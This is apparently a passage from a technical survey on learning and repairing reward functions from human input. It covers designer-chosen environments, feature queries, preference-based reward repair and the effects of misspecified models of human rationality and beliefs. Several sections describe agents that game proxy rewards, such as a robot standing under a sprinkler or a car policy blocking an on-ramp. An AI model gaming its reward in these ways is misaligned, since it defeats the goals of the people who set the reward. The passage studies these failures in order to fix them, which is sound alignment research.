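He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as speed and distance to other cars. The robot could choose from about 274,000 arrangements, and they tested the results on arrangements from a separate set of 91,000 in which the other cars started closer. Over nine rounds with simulated designers, the method led to less regret than showing the designers random arrangements or the ones with the nearest obstacles.

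The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted violations of seven kinds, including crashes, driving off the road and speeding. Rewards designed in environments the robot chose led to the fewest violations on average.

The robot tended to find failures, although it never searched for them directly. It picks environments where the rewards it still considers plausible lead to different behaviour, and the current reward is often wrong there. Some of the environments it chose were roads with little traffic, which a search for difficult situations would have skipped. In others, the car narrowly missed another vehicle and the experts rated its behaviour as bad, but a search for rule violations would have overlooked these cases because the car broke none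 of the seven rules.

Each proposal took about four minutes because it required solving 32,000 planning problems, one for each of 500 sampled rewards in each of 64 environments. The car being planned for was very simple, and He and Dragan leave open how to generate proposals when each problem requires training an agent.

The robot can also propose only the situations in its collection. If the simulator has no lava, Alice will never see any. Choosing from a collection is still an improvement, because whoever builds the simulator only has to include lava, without anticipating that the reward will handle it badly. For cars, recordings of real traffic could supply situations that nobody thought of.

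### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Alice may also leave something out of her demonstrations because she can't attend to everything at once. Suppose she shows a robot arm how to carry coffee. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from her laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detect such features from how much they vary. They simulate many demonstrators who do or don't care about each feature, and check which group the real demonstrations resemble. A language model removes features that don't matter for the task, and the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on the rest. This sends Alice back to the job she found difficult. Later in 2026, in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu had the robot ask for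 comparisons instead. It sorts the features into three groups and corrects what it learned from the demonstrations accordingly:

| Feature | Example | Corrected prior |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Keeping the cup upright | Keep what the demonstrations showed |
| Poorly taught | Distance from the laptop | Forget it and treat all weights as equally likely |
| Irrelevant | Distance from an apple | Assume a weight close to 0 |

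The robot fits a Gaussian to the posterior from the demonstrations, then leaves it unchanged for the well-taught features and flattens it for the poorly taught ones. For an irrelevant feature, it centres the weight on 0, with a spread that depends on how consistently the language model called the feature irrelevant when asked ten times. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so the robot can choose comparisons by ordinary information gain and the options will tend to differ in those features.

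The robot also names the feature it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on it when comparing. It interprets the answer assuming the person ignored everything else.

The simulations covered two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated person had taught one or two of the relevant features poorly. The standard method kept everything it had learned from the demonstrations, including the mistakes. Averaged over 20 set-ups, the corrected prior beat it by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the person had neglected both the distance to a bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the poorly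 taught features.

When the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, the corrected prior discarded good information, and the robot started out behind one that had sorted the features correctly. Telling the person what to focus on could also hurt performance. With one poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers kept raising the weight on that feature but gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

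In the user study, 12 people compared pairs of simulated coffee-carrying movements. Each person tried four versions in a balanced order, with the prior alone, the explanation alone, both, or neither. In each version they answered ten questions with the distance to the laptop poorly taught and ten with the distance to a person poorly taught. A program supplied the initial demonstrations, so everyone started from the same point.

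The table shows the results after ten questions. The second column is the average improvement over the standard version, divided by how much that improvement varied between people. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a rank of 1 is the best.

| Version | Improvement in learned reward | Workload | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected prior | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
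| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when the other was present (p = 0.002). With an explanation, people found the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and understood their purpose better (p = 0.026). But they didn't feel significantly more able to tell the robot what it needed to learn, and the differences in rank could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). One participant preferred to balance the features without being told where to look.

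The study shows that the method can work with real answers, though under favourable conditions. The robot always knew which features the demonstrations had neglected, so the study didn't test the sorting. The researchers also gave participants goals, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop, and measured how well the robot learned them, whereas Alice would have to decide for herself how much the laptop matters.

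Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of 12 people in their earlier study, who had guided a real robot arm by hand. Answering comparison questions was much less physically demanding, at 3.8 out of 100 against 31.7. Without physical effort, the difference in workload was small and not significant, at 20.1 against 22.7, so there was no clear sign that answering questions took less thought.

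## Repairing a reward function after it has produced bad behaviour

Inverse reward design relies on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumption that the designer's reward works fairly well in the setting the designer had in mind. But some rewards fail badly even in that setting. Suppose Alice has a robot water her tomatoes and rewards it for every tomato that looks wet to its camera. When the robot stands under the sprinkler, spray on the lens makes all eight tomatoes look wet. Her reward gives 8 for standing there, 5 for watering five tomatoes and 3 for watering three, so the robot stands under the sprinkler, which is worth 0 to Alice.

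Inverse reward design would draw the wrong conclusion from the sprinkler reward. Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to Alice's real goal and to the goal her reward literally describes. Suppose also that she could have written either this reward or one that leads to watering five tomatoes. With β = 1, an Alice who wants wet tomatoes would write the sprinkler reward 0.7% of the time, and an Alice who really values the sprinkler at 8 would write it 95% of the time. The robot therefore ends up 99% sure that Alice wants it under the sprinkler.

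Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed preference-based reward repair (PBRR) for cases like this. It keeps the reward the person wrote and learns what to add to or subtract from it.

### Learning a correction

The repaired reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

r̂(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where g is a neural network. Every possible intended reward equals the proxy plus some correction, so this form rules nothing out. The hope is that the proxy is wrong about only a few kinds of step, so that g is easier to learn than a whole reward. Each round has four steps:

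1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy, which is a known and tolerable way of behaving, such as an imitation of a few demonstrations.
3. Ask the person to compare trajectories from one with trajectories from the other.
4. Fit g again to all the comparisons so far.

The agent's behaviour shows what the proxy reward overrates. Suppose there are 100 options and it badly overrates one of them. A
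 person comparing random pairs would need 50 comparisons on average to find that option, because only one pair in 50 includes it, whereas PBRR includes it in the first comparison.

To fit g, the method minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = −Σ log P(the person's answer) + λ₁ · average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · average of g(τ_preferred)²

Here g(τ) is the total correction along a trajectory. The first part is the usual Boltzmann model of comparisons. The λ₁ average penalizes any change to pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, the λ₂ average penalizes raising the reward of the better trajectory, so the correction with the smallest penalty lowers the reward of the worse one.

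Suppose the reference policy waters three tomatoes, and Alice prefers this to standing under the sprinkler. The proxy scores are 3 and 8, respectively, so the model gives her answer a probability of 0.7%, and the first part of the loss is 5.0. The network could lower the sprinkler total by 6 or raise the tomato total by 6. Either change puts the tomato trajectory ahead by 1, raising the probability of her answer to 73% and cutting the first part of the loss to 0.31. But raising the tomato total also adds 36λ₂ to the loss, while lowering the sprinkler total adds nothing.

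| Behaviour | Value to Alice | Proxy | Sprinkler lowered | Reference raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand under the sprinkler | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Water three tomatoes (reference) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Water five tomatoes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the sprinkler lowered, the robot goes on to water five tomatoes, which nobody has shown it or asked about. With the reference raised, it would just copy the reference policy. (The 6 is only for illustration. With a single comparison, the first part of the loss keeps shrinking as the sprinkler's score falls, so the length of training decides where it stops.)

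Next, Alice compares five tomatoes with three and prefers five, which the proxy already ranked higher. Widening the gap between their rewards by 2 would lower the first part of the loss from 0.13 to 0.02 but add 2λ₁, so with λ₁ = 1 the network changes almost nothing. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the person's answers eventually outweigh the assumption that when the proxy is wrong, it rates outcomes too highly.

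### Four rewards that lead to bad behaviour

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulated environments where earlier researchers had found reward hacking.

| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | What the agent does | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
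| Give insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Merge automated cars onto a highway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Water tomatoes in a gridworld | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters some of the tomatoes | 361 |

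Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with learning a reward from scratch, with an earlier way of learning corrections, and with versions of both that penalised the agent for straying from the reference policy. Another baseline, taken from *Correlated Proxies*, maximised the proxy with such a penalty. They used the true reward to choose the best penalty for this baseline, which made it a strong one. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the states a reference policy visits, but the correlation breaks down under optimisation.

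With three random seeds, PBRR finished equal to or better than every baseline in all four environments, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. After two rounds it was much better than the baselines everywhere except in traffic, where it only matched learning from scratch. Three seeds are few for methods with such variable results, so the researchers later ran six more. With all nine, PBRR was significantly better than every baseline in at least one round in each environment except traffic. No baseline significantly beat it after the first round of comparisons.

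Both the loss and the choice of comparisons contributed to PBRR's performance. With the ordinary comparison loss, PBRR was less stable and did worse in every environment. In the gridworld, this version raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered, and the agent stopped looking for others, as in the last column of the sprinkler example. PBRR worked about as well with an untrained, randomly initialised reference policy, so the reference policy doesn't have to be good. But the proxy has to contain some information about the goal, since PBRR never came close to the best policy in the gridworld when the proxy was a random neural network.

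A program that knew the true reward answered all the comparisons, following the Boltzmann rule. In the gridworld, slightly noisier answers made no difference, but performance fell when the noise was doubled, which would cut the program's chance of ranking a pair correctly from 90% to 75%, for example. The number of comparisons is also unrealistic for a person, since one round of the pandemic task would take 52 hours at half a minute per comparison. These comparisons pair each of 79 trajectories from the agent with each of 79 from the reference policy, so a person could probably give much of the same information by ranking the 158 trajectories.

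A repaired reward can also fail when a new policy is trained on it for longer than during the repair. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the final rewards, performance held up or improved in the pandemic and traffic tasks but eventually declined in the glucose task, probably because the repaired reward still overrates some behaviour that the agent had not yet found. They recommend training a new policy for only as long as during the repair. That advice is awkward for a patient's insulin controller, because it means the reward is safe to optimise only up to a point.

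### What the theorems cover

Two of the paper's theorems show that the total reward lost while the method learns over T rounds grows no faster than about √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards 0. These theorems apply to a variant of the method that requires the true reward to be linear in known features. When comparing the agent with the reference policy would be too uninformative, the variant instead compares two policies that could both still be the best and whose behaviour differs most in ways the data leave uncertain. Finding such policies is intractable with neural networks, so the researchers left this step out of the main experiments and tried it only in three random environments with six states each.

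Another theorem does cover the version used in the experiments. If the agent's policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. However, the proof assumes that the person compares every possible pair of trajectories without error, judging each by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. In the experiments, the simulated person made errors and judged trajectories by total reward. The guarantee is also weak when the reference policy is poor. If that policy is random, for example, the theorem only guarantees that the agent does no worse than random behaviour.

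The tested version can get stuck above that level. Suppose Alice's proxy reward undervalues one corner of the garden, so watering all eight tomatoes scores only 4 when it is worth 8 to her. After the repair, the robot waters five tomatoes, and every comparison shows that five is better than three. The proxy already ranked that pair correctly, so the loss discourages further changes, and the robot never tries watering all eight.

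### When the proxy is already a good start

The earlier way of learning corrections comes from Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*. They also add a learned correction to a given reward, but they fit it with the ordinary comparison loss. They derive it from Bayes' rule, with a Gaussian prior centred on the given reward r⁰. The most probable correction r′ maximises

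log P(answers | r⁰ + r′) − r′² / 2σ²

where σ is how far they expect r⁰ to be off. In practice, they drop the penalty and cap the correction at 1 in either direction per step, so the method can't fix an error much larger than that.

Cao and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with ten seeds per task. The given reward was either a simple handwritten one (such as the distance from the hand to the object), written by GPT-5, or learned from demonstrations. All three made learning from comparisons faster. On a button-pressing task where 10% of the answers were wrong, the handwritten reward raised the success rate from 16.0% to 98.8%. With 15% wrong, it still helped, but the rate rose only from 2.3% to 46.0%. The method also did better than learning from scratch with 400 comparisons from human volunteers, but the volunteers saw a total reward above each clip, so this wasn't a clean test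 of their own judgement.

The same method did badly in the tomato gridworld. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the agent headed for the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way. Comparisons among its own trajectories showed that passing more of these tomatoes was better, so the correction raised their reward. The agent then kept returning to the same part of the garden and never saw the rest. They suspect that Cao and colleagues' rewards worked because they already led the robot towards its goal. But a wrong reward doesn't always prevent the method from working. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of their handwritten reward, the robot still learned to press the button every time, because the correction network receives the given reward as an input and learned to invert it.

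For language models, *IR³* (2026) proposes repairs that require the reward to be split first into a clean part and a part that encourages hacking. One retrains the model on the clean part alone. Another subtracts the hacking part as a penalty. A third sets a limit on hacking and automatically raises the penalty whenever the model exceeds it.

### One corrected reward or a posterior

PBRR and residual reward models both end with a single reward function, which the agent then treats as the goal. Singha notes that this is the usual practice with rewards learned from comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates the risk with two actions whose estimated rewards are almost equal, but the slightly higher estimate is much more uncertain. Suppose the estimates are 5.1 and 5.0, with standard deviations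 of 4 and 0.1. An agent that maximises the estimate takes the first action. If the errors are normally distributed, it gains 0.1 on average over the second action but has a 15% chance of doing worse by 4 or more. An agent with a posterior over rewards could make the same choice, or it could be cautious and take the second action.

The difference is clearest with lava. If Alice's reward gives lava 0 and none of the comparisons include lava, the Gaussian prior above would still put its reward at 0 give or take σ, so a cautious planner could avoid it. Keeping only the single most probable reward would give lava 0 and lose that uncertainty. PBRR gives lava 0 plus whatever the network outputs for something it has never seen, with no indication that the number is a guess. Without a posterior, the agent also can't choose questions by information gain.

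A posterior can also recover from a terrible proxy, as long as the real goal is among its candidates. In the sprinkler example, inverse reward design left the robot 99% sure of the wrong goal. If Alice then says she prefers three watered tomatoes to the sprinkler, the robot returns to 50–50. A second, independent answer of the same kind makes it 99% sure that she wants her tomatoes watered. PBRR needed only one answer because it never treated the agent's bad behaviour as evidence that she wanted it.

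The bigger problem with a posterior is the computation it requires. He and Dragan maintain one throughout the design process by reweighting and resampling a set of candidate rewards after every revision. They describe planning under all of these candidates with reinforcement learning as intractable if done naively. PBRR trains one policy per round and needs no prior, list of features or record of the training environment. He and Dragan's update for rewards that must work everywhere also treats each revision as independent of earlier ones, although engineers usually edit their last version. The update therefore counts a mistake again each time a revision leaves it in place.

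Repairing a single reward is the better choice when the bad behaviour appears in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, and the agent will later work under much the same conditions. Traffic control on one known stretch of highway might be such a case. A posterior over reward functions is worth the extra computation when the agent will meet things the repair didn't cover and can't undo its mistakes, provided someone can list sensible candidate rewards.

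It may be possible to combine the two by keeping a posterior over the correction. Zhou and Biyik's method for neural networks starts from a fitted network, and a repaired reward could be that starting point. The posterior would help only if it were well calibrated. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary comparisons make calibration harder, because someone who is 51% sure gives the same label as someone who is 99% sure. They suggest recording people's confidence along with their preferences.

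## Errors from a wrong model of the person

Unless Alice reports how confident she is, the robot has to assume how reliable her choices are. It also has to assume which options she considered, how she thinks the world works and what kinds of mistake she makes. All these assumptions go into the likelihood. If one is wrong, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, which may show no sign of the error.

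### A wrong rationality coefficient

In the earlier choice between the dirt path and the grass shortcut, Alice's true penalty for each grass cell is 3, so the path is worth 2 to her and the shortcut 1. The robot at first thinks the penalty is equally likely to be 3 or 2. The table shows the probability it gives to the correct penalty after seeing one choice.

| β the robot assumes | She takes the path | She takes the shortcut by mistake |
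|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 43% |
| 1 | 86% | 23% |
| 5 | more than 99.9% | 0.7% |

If her real β is 1, she makes this mistake 27% of the time. A robot that assumes β is 0.2 learns slowly, but one that assumes 5 becomes nearly certain of the wrong penalty after a single mistake. One correct choice then raises the probability it gives the right penalty from 0.7% to 99.3%. Such jumps from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the opposite one are a sign that the assumed β is too high.

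Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, conclude that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. They prove that if a choice falls short of the person's best option by Δ, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β·Δ). Here Δ is 1, so the upper bound is 0.7% for β = 5.

They also claim that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, and the claim is false in general. After seeing Alice take the path, a robot that assumes β = 1 would find a penalty of 10 more likely than 3, because a larger penalty makes her choice more probable. So a robot that assumes a low β can exaggerate her preferences, though this is usually less harmful than getting them backwards.

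The researchers' simulations support estimating β beforehand. A robot in a gridworld inferred a reward from five inputs of one type. When the simulated person was very unreliable, a robot that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that had estimated β, which did about as well as one that knew the true value. To estimate β, the researchers gave the simulated person four known rewards to pursue, collected five inputs for each, and picked the β that made those inputs most probable.

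Ghosal and colleagues also tested this on seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations and did not worsen what it learned from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type of input to ask for, since a robot that overrates Alice's driving will keep asking her to drive. Even when someone is equally unreliable at both, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations. An unreliable demonstrator picks almost at random from many trajectories, most of which reveal little, while the robot can choose two trajectories to compare that differ in a useful way.

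A wrong β does much less harm when the robot has unlimited data of one type. Suppose Alice takes the path 73% of the time. A robot with β = 1 infers that the path is worth 1 more to her, and a robot with β = 5 infers 0.2. If every difference shrinks by the same factor, the best route stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point, on the condition that the method allows rewards of the rescaled size. But the scale matters when the robot has a short list of candidate rewards or combines inputs that differ in reliability. This is why one overrated demonstration could outweigh hundreds of other inputs in Baur and colleagues' tests.

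β is hard to estimate mainly because doing so requires someone to pursue a goal they were given, and Alice may be more or less careful with her own goals. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a low β when there is no good estimate.

### A wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

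Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shopper who likes the packaging values the flashy pack at 1 more than the plain one, and a shopper who doesn't values it at 2 less. With β = 1 and even prior odds, the robot is 86% sure after one purchase that the shopper likes the packaging, and more than 99.9% sure after five. It should still be at 50%, because a shopper who sees only the flashy pack will buy it whether or not they like the packaging.

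The inference can also reverse. Suppose Alice can take a route with four lava cells or one with eight, and she takes the one with four. The robot doesn't know whether each lava cell is worth −1 or +1 to her.

| Lava cells on the routes the robot thinks she had | Probability that she dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 4 or 8 (correct) | 98% |
| 0, 2, 4 or 8 | 47% |
| 0, 2 or 4 | 2% |

In the second row, the robot's list of her options wrongly includes a route that avoids lava, but it also includes a worse route that she did turn down. The effects of these two routes on the robot's inference roughly cancel. In the last row, the list leaves out the worse route. Her choice is then the worst on the list, so the robot infers that she likes lava.

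Freedman and colleagues measured how often this matters by giving simulated people and robots random lists of demonstrations in four gridworlds. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real list, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Did the person have the best option? | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Shorter | 0.04 |
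| Yes | Longer | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Longer | 0.23 |
| No | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most of these mistakes were harmless. The average of 2.06 comes from a few very bad runs, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the lists turns one case into the other without changing what the person picks. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly 0 under this symmetry. The proof assumes that both orders are equally likely, but real blind spots aren't random in this way.

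They also tried a more realistic blind spot, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. The only such routes were long and crossed lava, but the robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava. This one mistake led to a regret of 0.67.

A robot can misread a written reward in the same way. Suppose Alice's software accepts penalties but not bonuses. In the four-candidate example, she could write only a or b, and both keep the robot off the grass. Her choice would reveal nothing, so the probability that she dislikes grass should stay at the prior of 75%. A robot that thinks she could have written any of the four raises it to 91%.

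Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short. This makes the worst case less likely, but it doesn't help if Alice overlooked the best option, as the 47% in the lava example shows. They also suggest that the robot fall back on safe behaviour if she does something that isn't on its list. The two suggestions conflict, because the longer the list, the less often she will do something that isn't on it. The most reliable remedy is to show her the options, as in a comparison.

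### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

Alice may also act sensibly on a mistaken belief about how the world works. Suppose she is steering a robot towards a flower bed two cells away and wants it to stop one cell short. She presses "forward" once, expecting the robot to move one cell, but the floor is slippery and the robot slides into the flowers.

The robot considers two possible goals. In the first, stopping short is worth 2 to her and entering the bed is worth −2. In the second, entering the bed is worth 2 and stopping short is worth 0. Staying put is worth 0 in both. The robot gives the correct goal a probability of only 12% if it assumes she knew about the slippery floor, but 64% if it uses her own beliefs about the floor.

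Mechergui and Sreedharan's method needed the robot to know what the person believed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate those beliefs from behaviour. The person follows a Boltzmann rule, with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), but calculates the values using their own idea of what each action does:

Q(s, a) = Σ T_P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

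V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Here T_P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the person gives to reaching state s′. The method has three steps:

1. Watch the person do several tasks whose rewards the robot knows.
2. Find the T_P that makes their actions most probable.
3. On a new task, infer the reward using T_P instead of the real dynamics.

One task isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because a belief that every action leads straight to the target could explain any behavior. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They can also assume that the person expects each action to have an effect that some action really has, as when someone confuses left with right.

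In a simulated gridworld, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed on demonstrations from someone with false beliefs, while the three-step method recovered accurate rewards. Learning the beliefs and the reward together was better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Twelve people then played a lunar lander game. Their actions would have made the most sense if the game ran more slowly, which fits the researchers' observation that players seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers used the estimated beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, then replaced the player's action with one that would get there in the actual game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also rated their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions at 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.75 without help.

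This shows that the estimated beliefs are useful, but is weaker evidence that they are correct. The help also lowered the lander's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone. The study with real players didn't test reward inference.

Mistaken beliefs cause consistent errors, such as always braking too late. The method for estimating these beliefs assumes that they stay fixed, so it doesn't suit someone who is still getting used to the controls. In the continuous tasks, it also estimated at most seven parameters of the dynamics, and Reddy and colleagues say that learning more would require better ways of ruling out implausible beliefs.

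### Systematic bias treated as random noise

Systematic mistakes add up over many choices, while random ones average out. Suppose one café is two steps from Alice and another is six steps away, and she would get 1 point more from the farther one. The robot knows that the difference is 1 but not which café is better. With β = 1, each visit multiplies the robot's odds that the café she visits is the better one by e, or about 2.7.

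If her mistakes are random, she goes to the far café on about 15 of 20 days, and the robot's odds are then 22,000 to 1 in favour of the right answer. But if she never thinks more than four steps ahead, she goes to the near café every day, and after 20 days the odds are about 485 million to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Lowering β to 0.1 only delays the problem. The robot then assigns the wrong answer a probability of 88% after 20 days and more than 99.9% after 100.

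*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares a robot that is given the person's bias with one that assumes ordinary Boltzmann mistakes. In random environments and a simulated car, the wrong assumption made reward inference far worse than the biases themselves did. When the robot had a correct model of the bias, some biases even made the reward easier to infer.

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether estimating β makes up for not knowing a person's bias. It helped when the person was short-sighted or judged an experience by its most intense moment, though a robot that knew the bias often still did much better. It didn't help when the person was optimistic and overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β was similar for every reward with short-sighted people, so an estimate from one task carried over to the next, but it varied more with optimistic people.

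The same problem arises when designers rank states one at a time, when a robot mistakes a learner for an expert, and when it mistakes Alice's divided attention for indifference.

One remedy is to build the bias into the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list models of people who are sensitive to risk, or who discount the near future steeply and the distant future less so. Building in a bias works only if someone has already thought of it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning to map behaviour directly to reward, using examples where the reward is already known. No one has to specify the bias, but the examples have to come from people who make the same mistakes on similar tasks. Learning both the bias and the goal from the same behaviour is limited by an impossibility result, which the next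 section covers.

### Whether small errors stay small

No model of Alice will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that for any set of observed actions from a continuous range, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very different from the inferred one.

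In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They like small numbers but greatly overrate a tiny range around 1, so they pick 1. The robot sees this choice and infers that they like large numbers. The range can be so narrow that it hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, yet it contains the only number the robot saw.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. Under two further conditions, they derive a limit on the error:

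average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c)·D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the person's choices differ from the model's predictions, averaged over the states the person visits. If the model predicts a 50% chance of taking the dirt path and the real chance is 73%, D is 0.11. The conditions are:

- **A unique answer.** Exactly one reward fits the data best.
- **Log-concavity.** As a reward weight changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c. An action that becomes less attractive as the weight rises can't later become more attractive again.

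With D = 0.11 and c = 1, the typical error in the weights is at most about 0.5. With c = 0.01, the limit rises to 4.7, so it is of little use unless c is reasonably large. Hong and colleagues also give an example that breaks the second condition. In a grid of nine cells, going up is best when a weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They derive limits on D for particular mistakes too, but these are very loose. Suppose there are five actions, rewards are between −1 and 1, and the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the person's is 0.97. The formula guarantees only that D is at most 167.

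Their experiments were more encouraging. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the person improved, both for simulated people who were short-sighted, had false beliefs or were still learning, and for a policy trained to imitate ten people playing a lunar lander game. But each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves few ways for the inference to go wrong. In the test based on human play, they also improved the model by mixing in more and more of the imitation policy, so each step brought the model closer to that policy.

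*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which mistakes each standard model tolerates when the robot has unlimited data.

| Model of the person | Mistakes that leave the best behaviour correct | Mistakes that leave the ranking of all policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
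| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best action most often and sometimes takes each of the others | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (a version of the maximum-entropy model) | A wrong noise level, and others that are hard to describe | Only a wrong noise level |

The Boltzmann model is therefore quite robust if the robot only has to find the best behaviour in the environment where it watched the person. It still fails for short-sighted Alice, because her most frequent choice is the wrong café. None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

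That result requires exactly the right behaviour or ranking, so it doesn't show how bad a small mistake can be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a distance of at least 0.5.

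A small error in the assumed discount factor can distort the reward the robot infers. Suppose each state s has an arbitrary number Φ(s), and γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) is added to the reward for each step. If γ is the person's discount factor, these additions cancel along every route, so the person behaves the same with or without them. But if the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the real one is 0.91, additions computed with 0.90 leave −0.01·Φ(next state) at each step. If Φ is −1,000 for lava and 0 everywhere else, that amounts to a bonus of 10 for entering lava.

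Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, is safe against small errors in the observed behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who prefers dirt to grass by 0.001 takes the dirt path 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.975% of the time, so a tiny error can make one look like the other. This is the largest possible mistake under their distance measure, although Alice would lose only 0.001 by taking the wrong path.

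Hong and colleagues have been criticised for measuring error by the distance between weights. Doubling every weight produces a large distance without changing the best behaviour, while two sets of tiny weights can be close together even though their signs are opposite. The same critics point out that usually more than one reward fits the data best.

The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate's guarantees have to hold for every possible reward, including odd ones with values of −1,000 that almost cancel. A robot that considers only simple rewards, such as one weight for grass and one for lava, may never encounter these cases. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must then be among the remaining candidates. Methods that learn a reward with a neural network restrict the candidates far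 less, so I expect them to be more exposed to the problem.

Newer work clarifies the conditions but still requires them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task's objective, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own objective does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The proof assumes that a reward close to the true one fully explains the demonstrator's behaviour. Skalse and Abate had already shown that the Boltzmann model tolerates essentially this kind of mistake. Short-sighted Alice doesn't meet the proof's assumption.

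*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in the model of the person from errors in fitting that model to data. Better fitting reduces only the second kind. If the model of the person is wrong, the method still finds a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's actual reward.

### Finding the faulty assumption

The robot can therefore fit Alice's past choices well and still misunderstand her. The tests below check for specific mistakes, and several use tasks where the robot already knows the goal.

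| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
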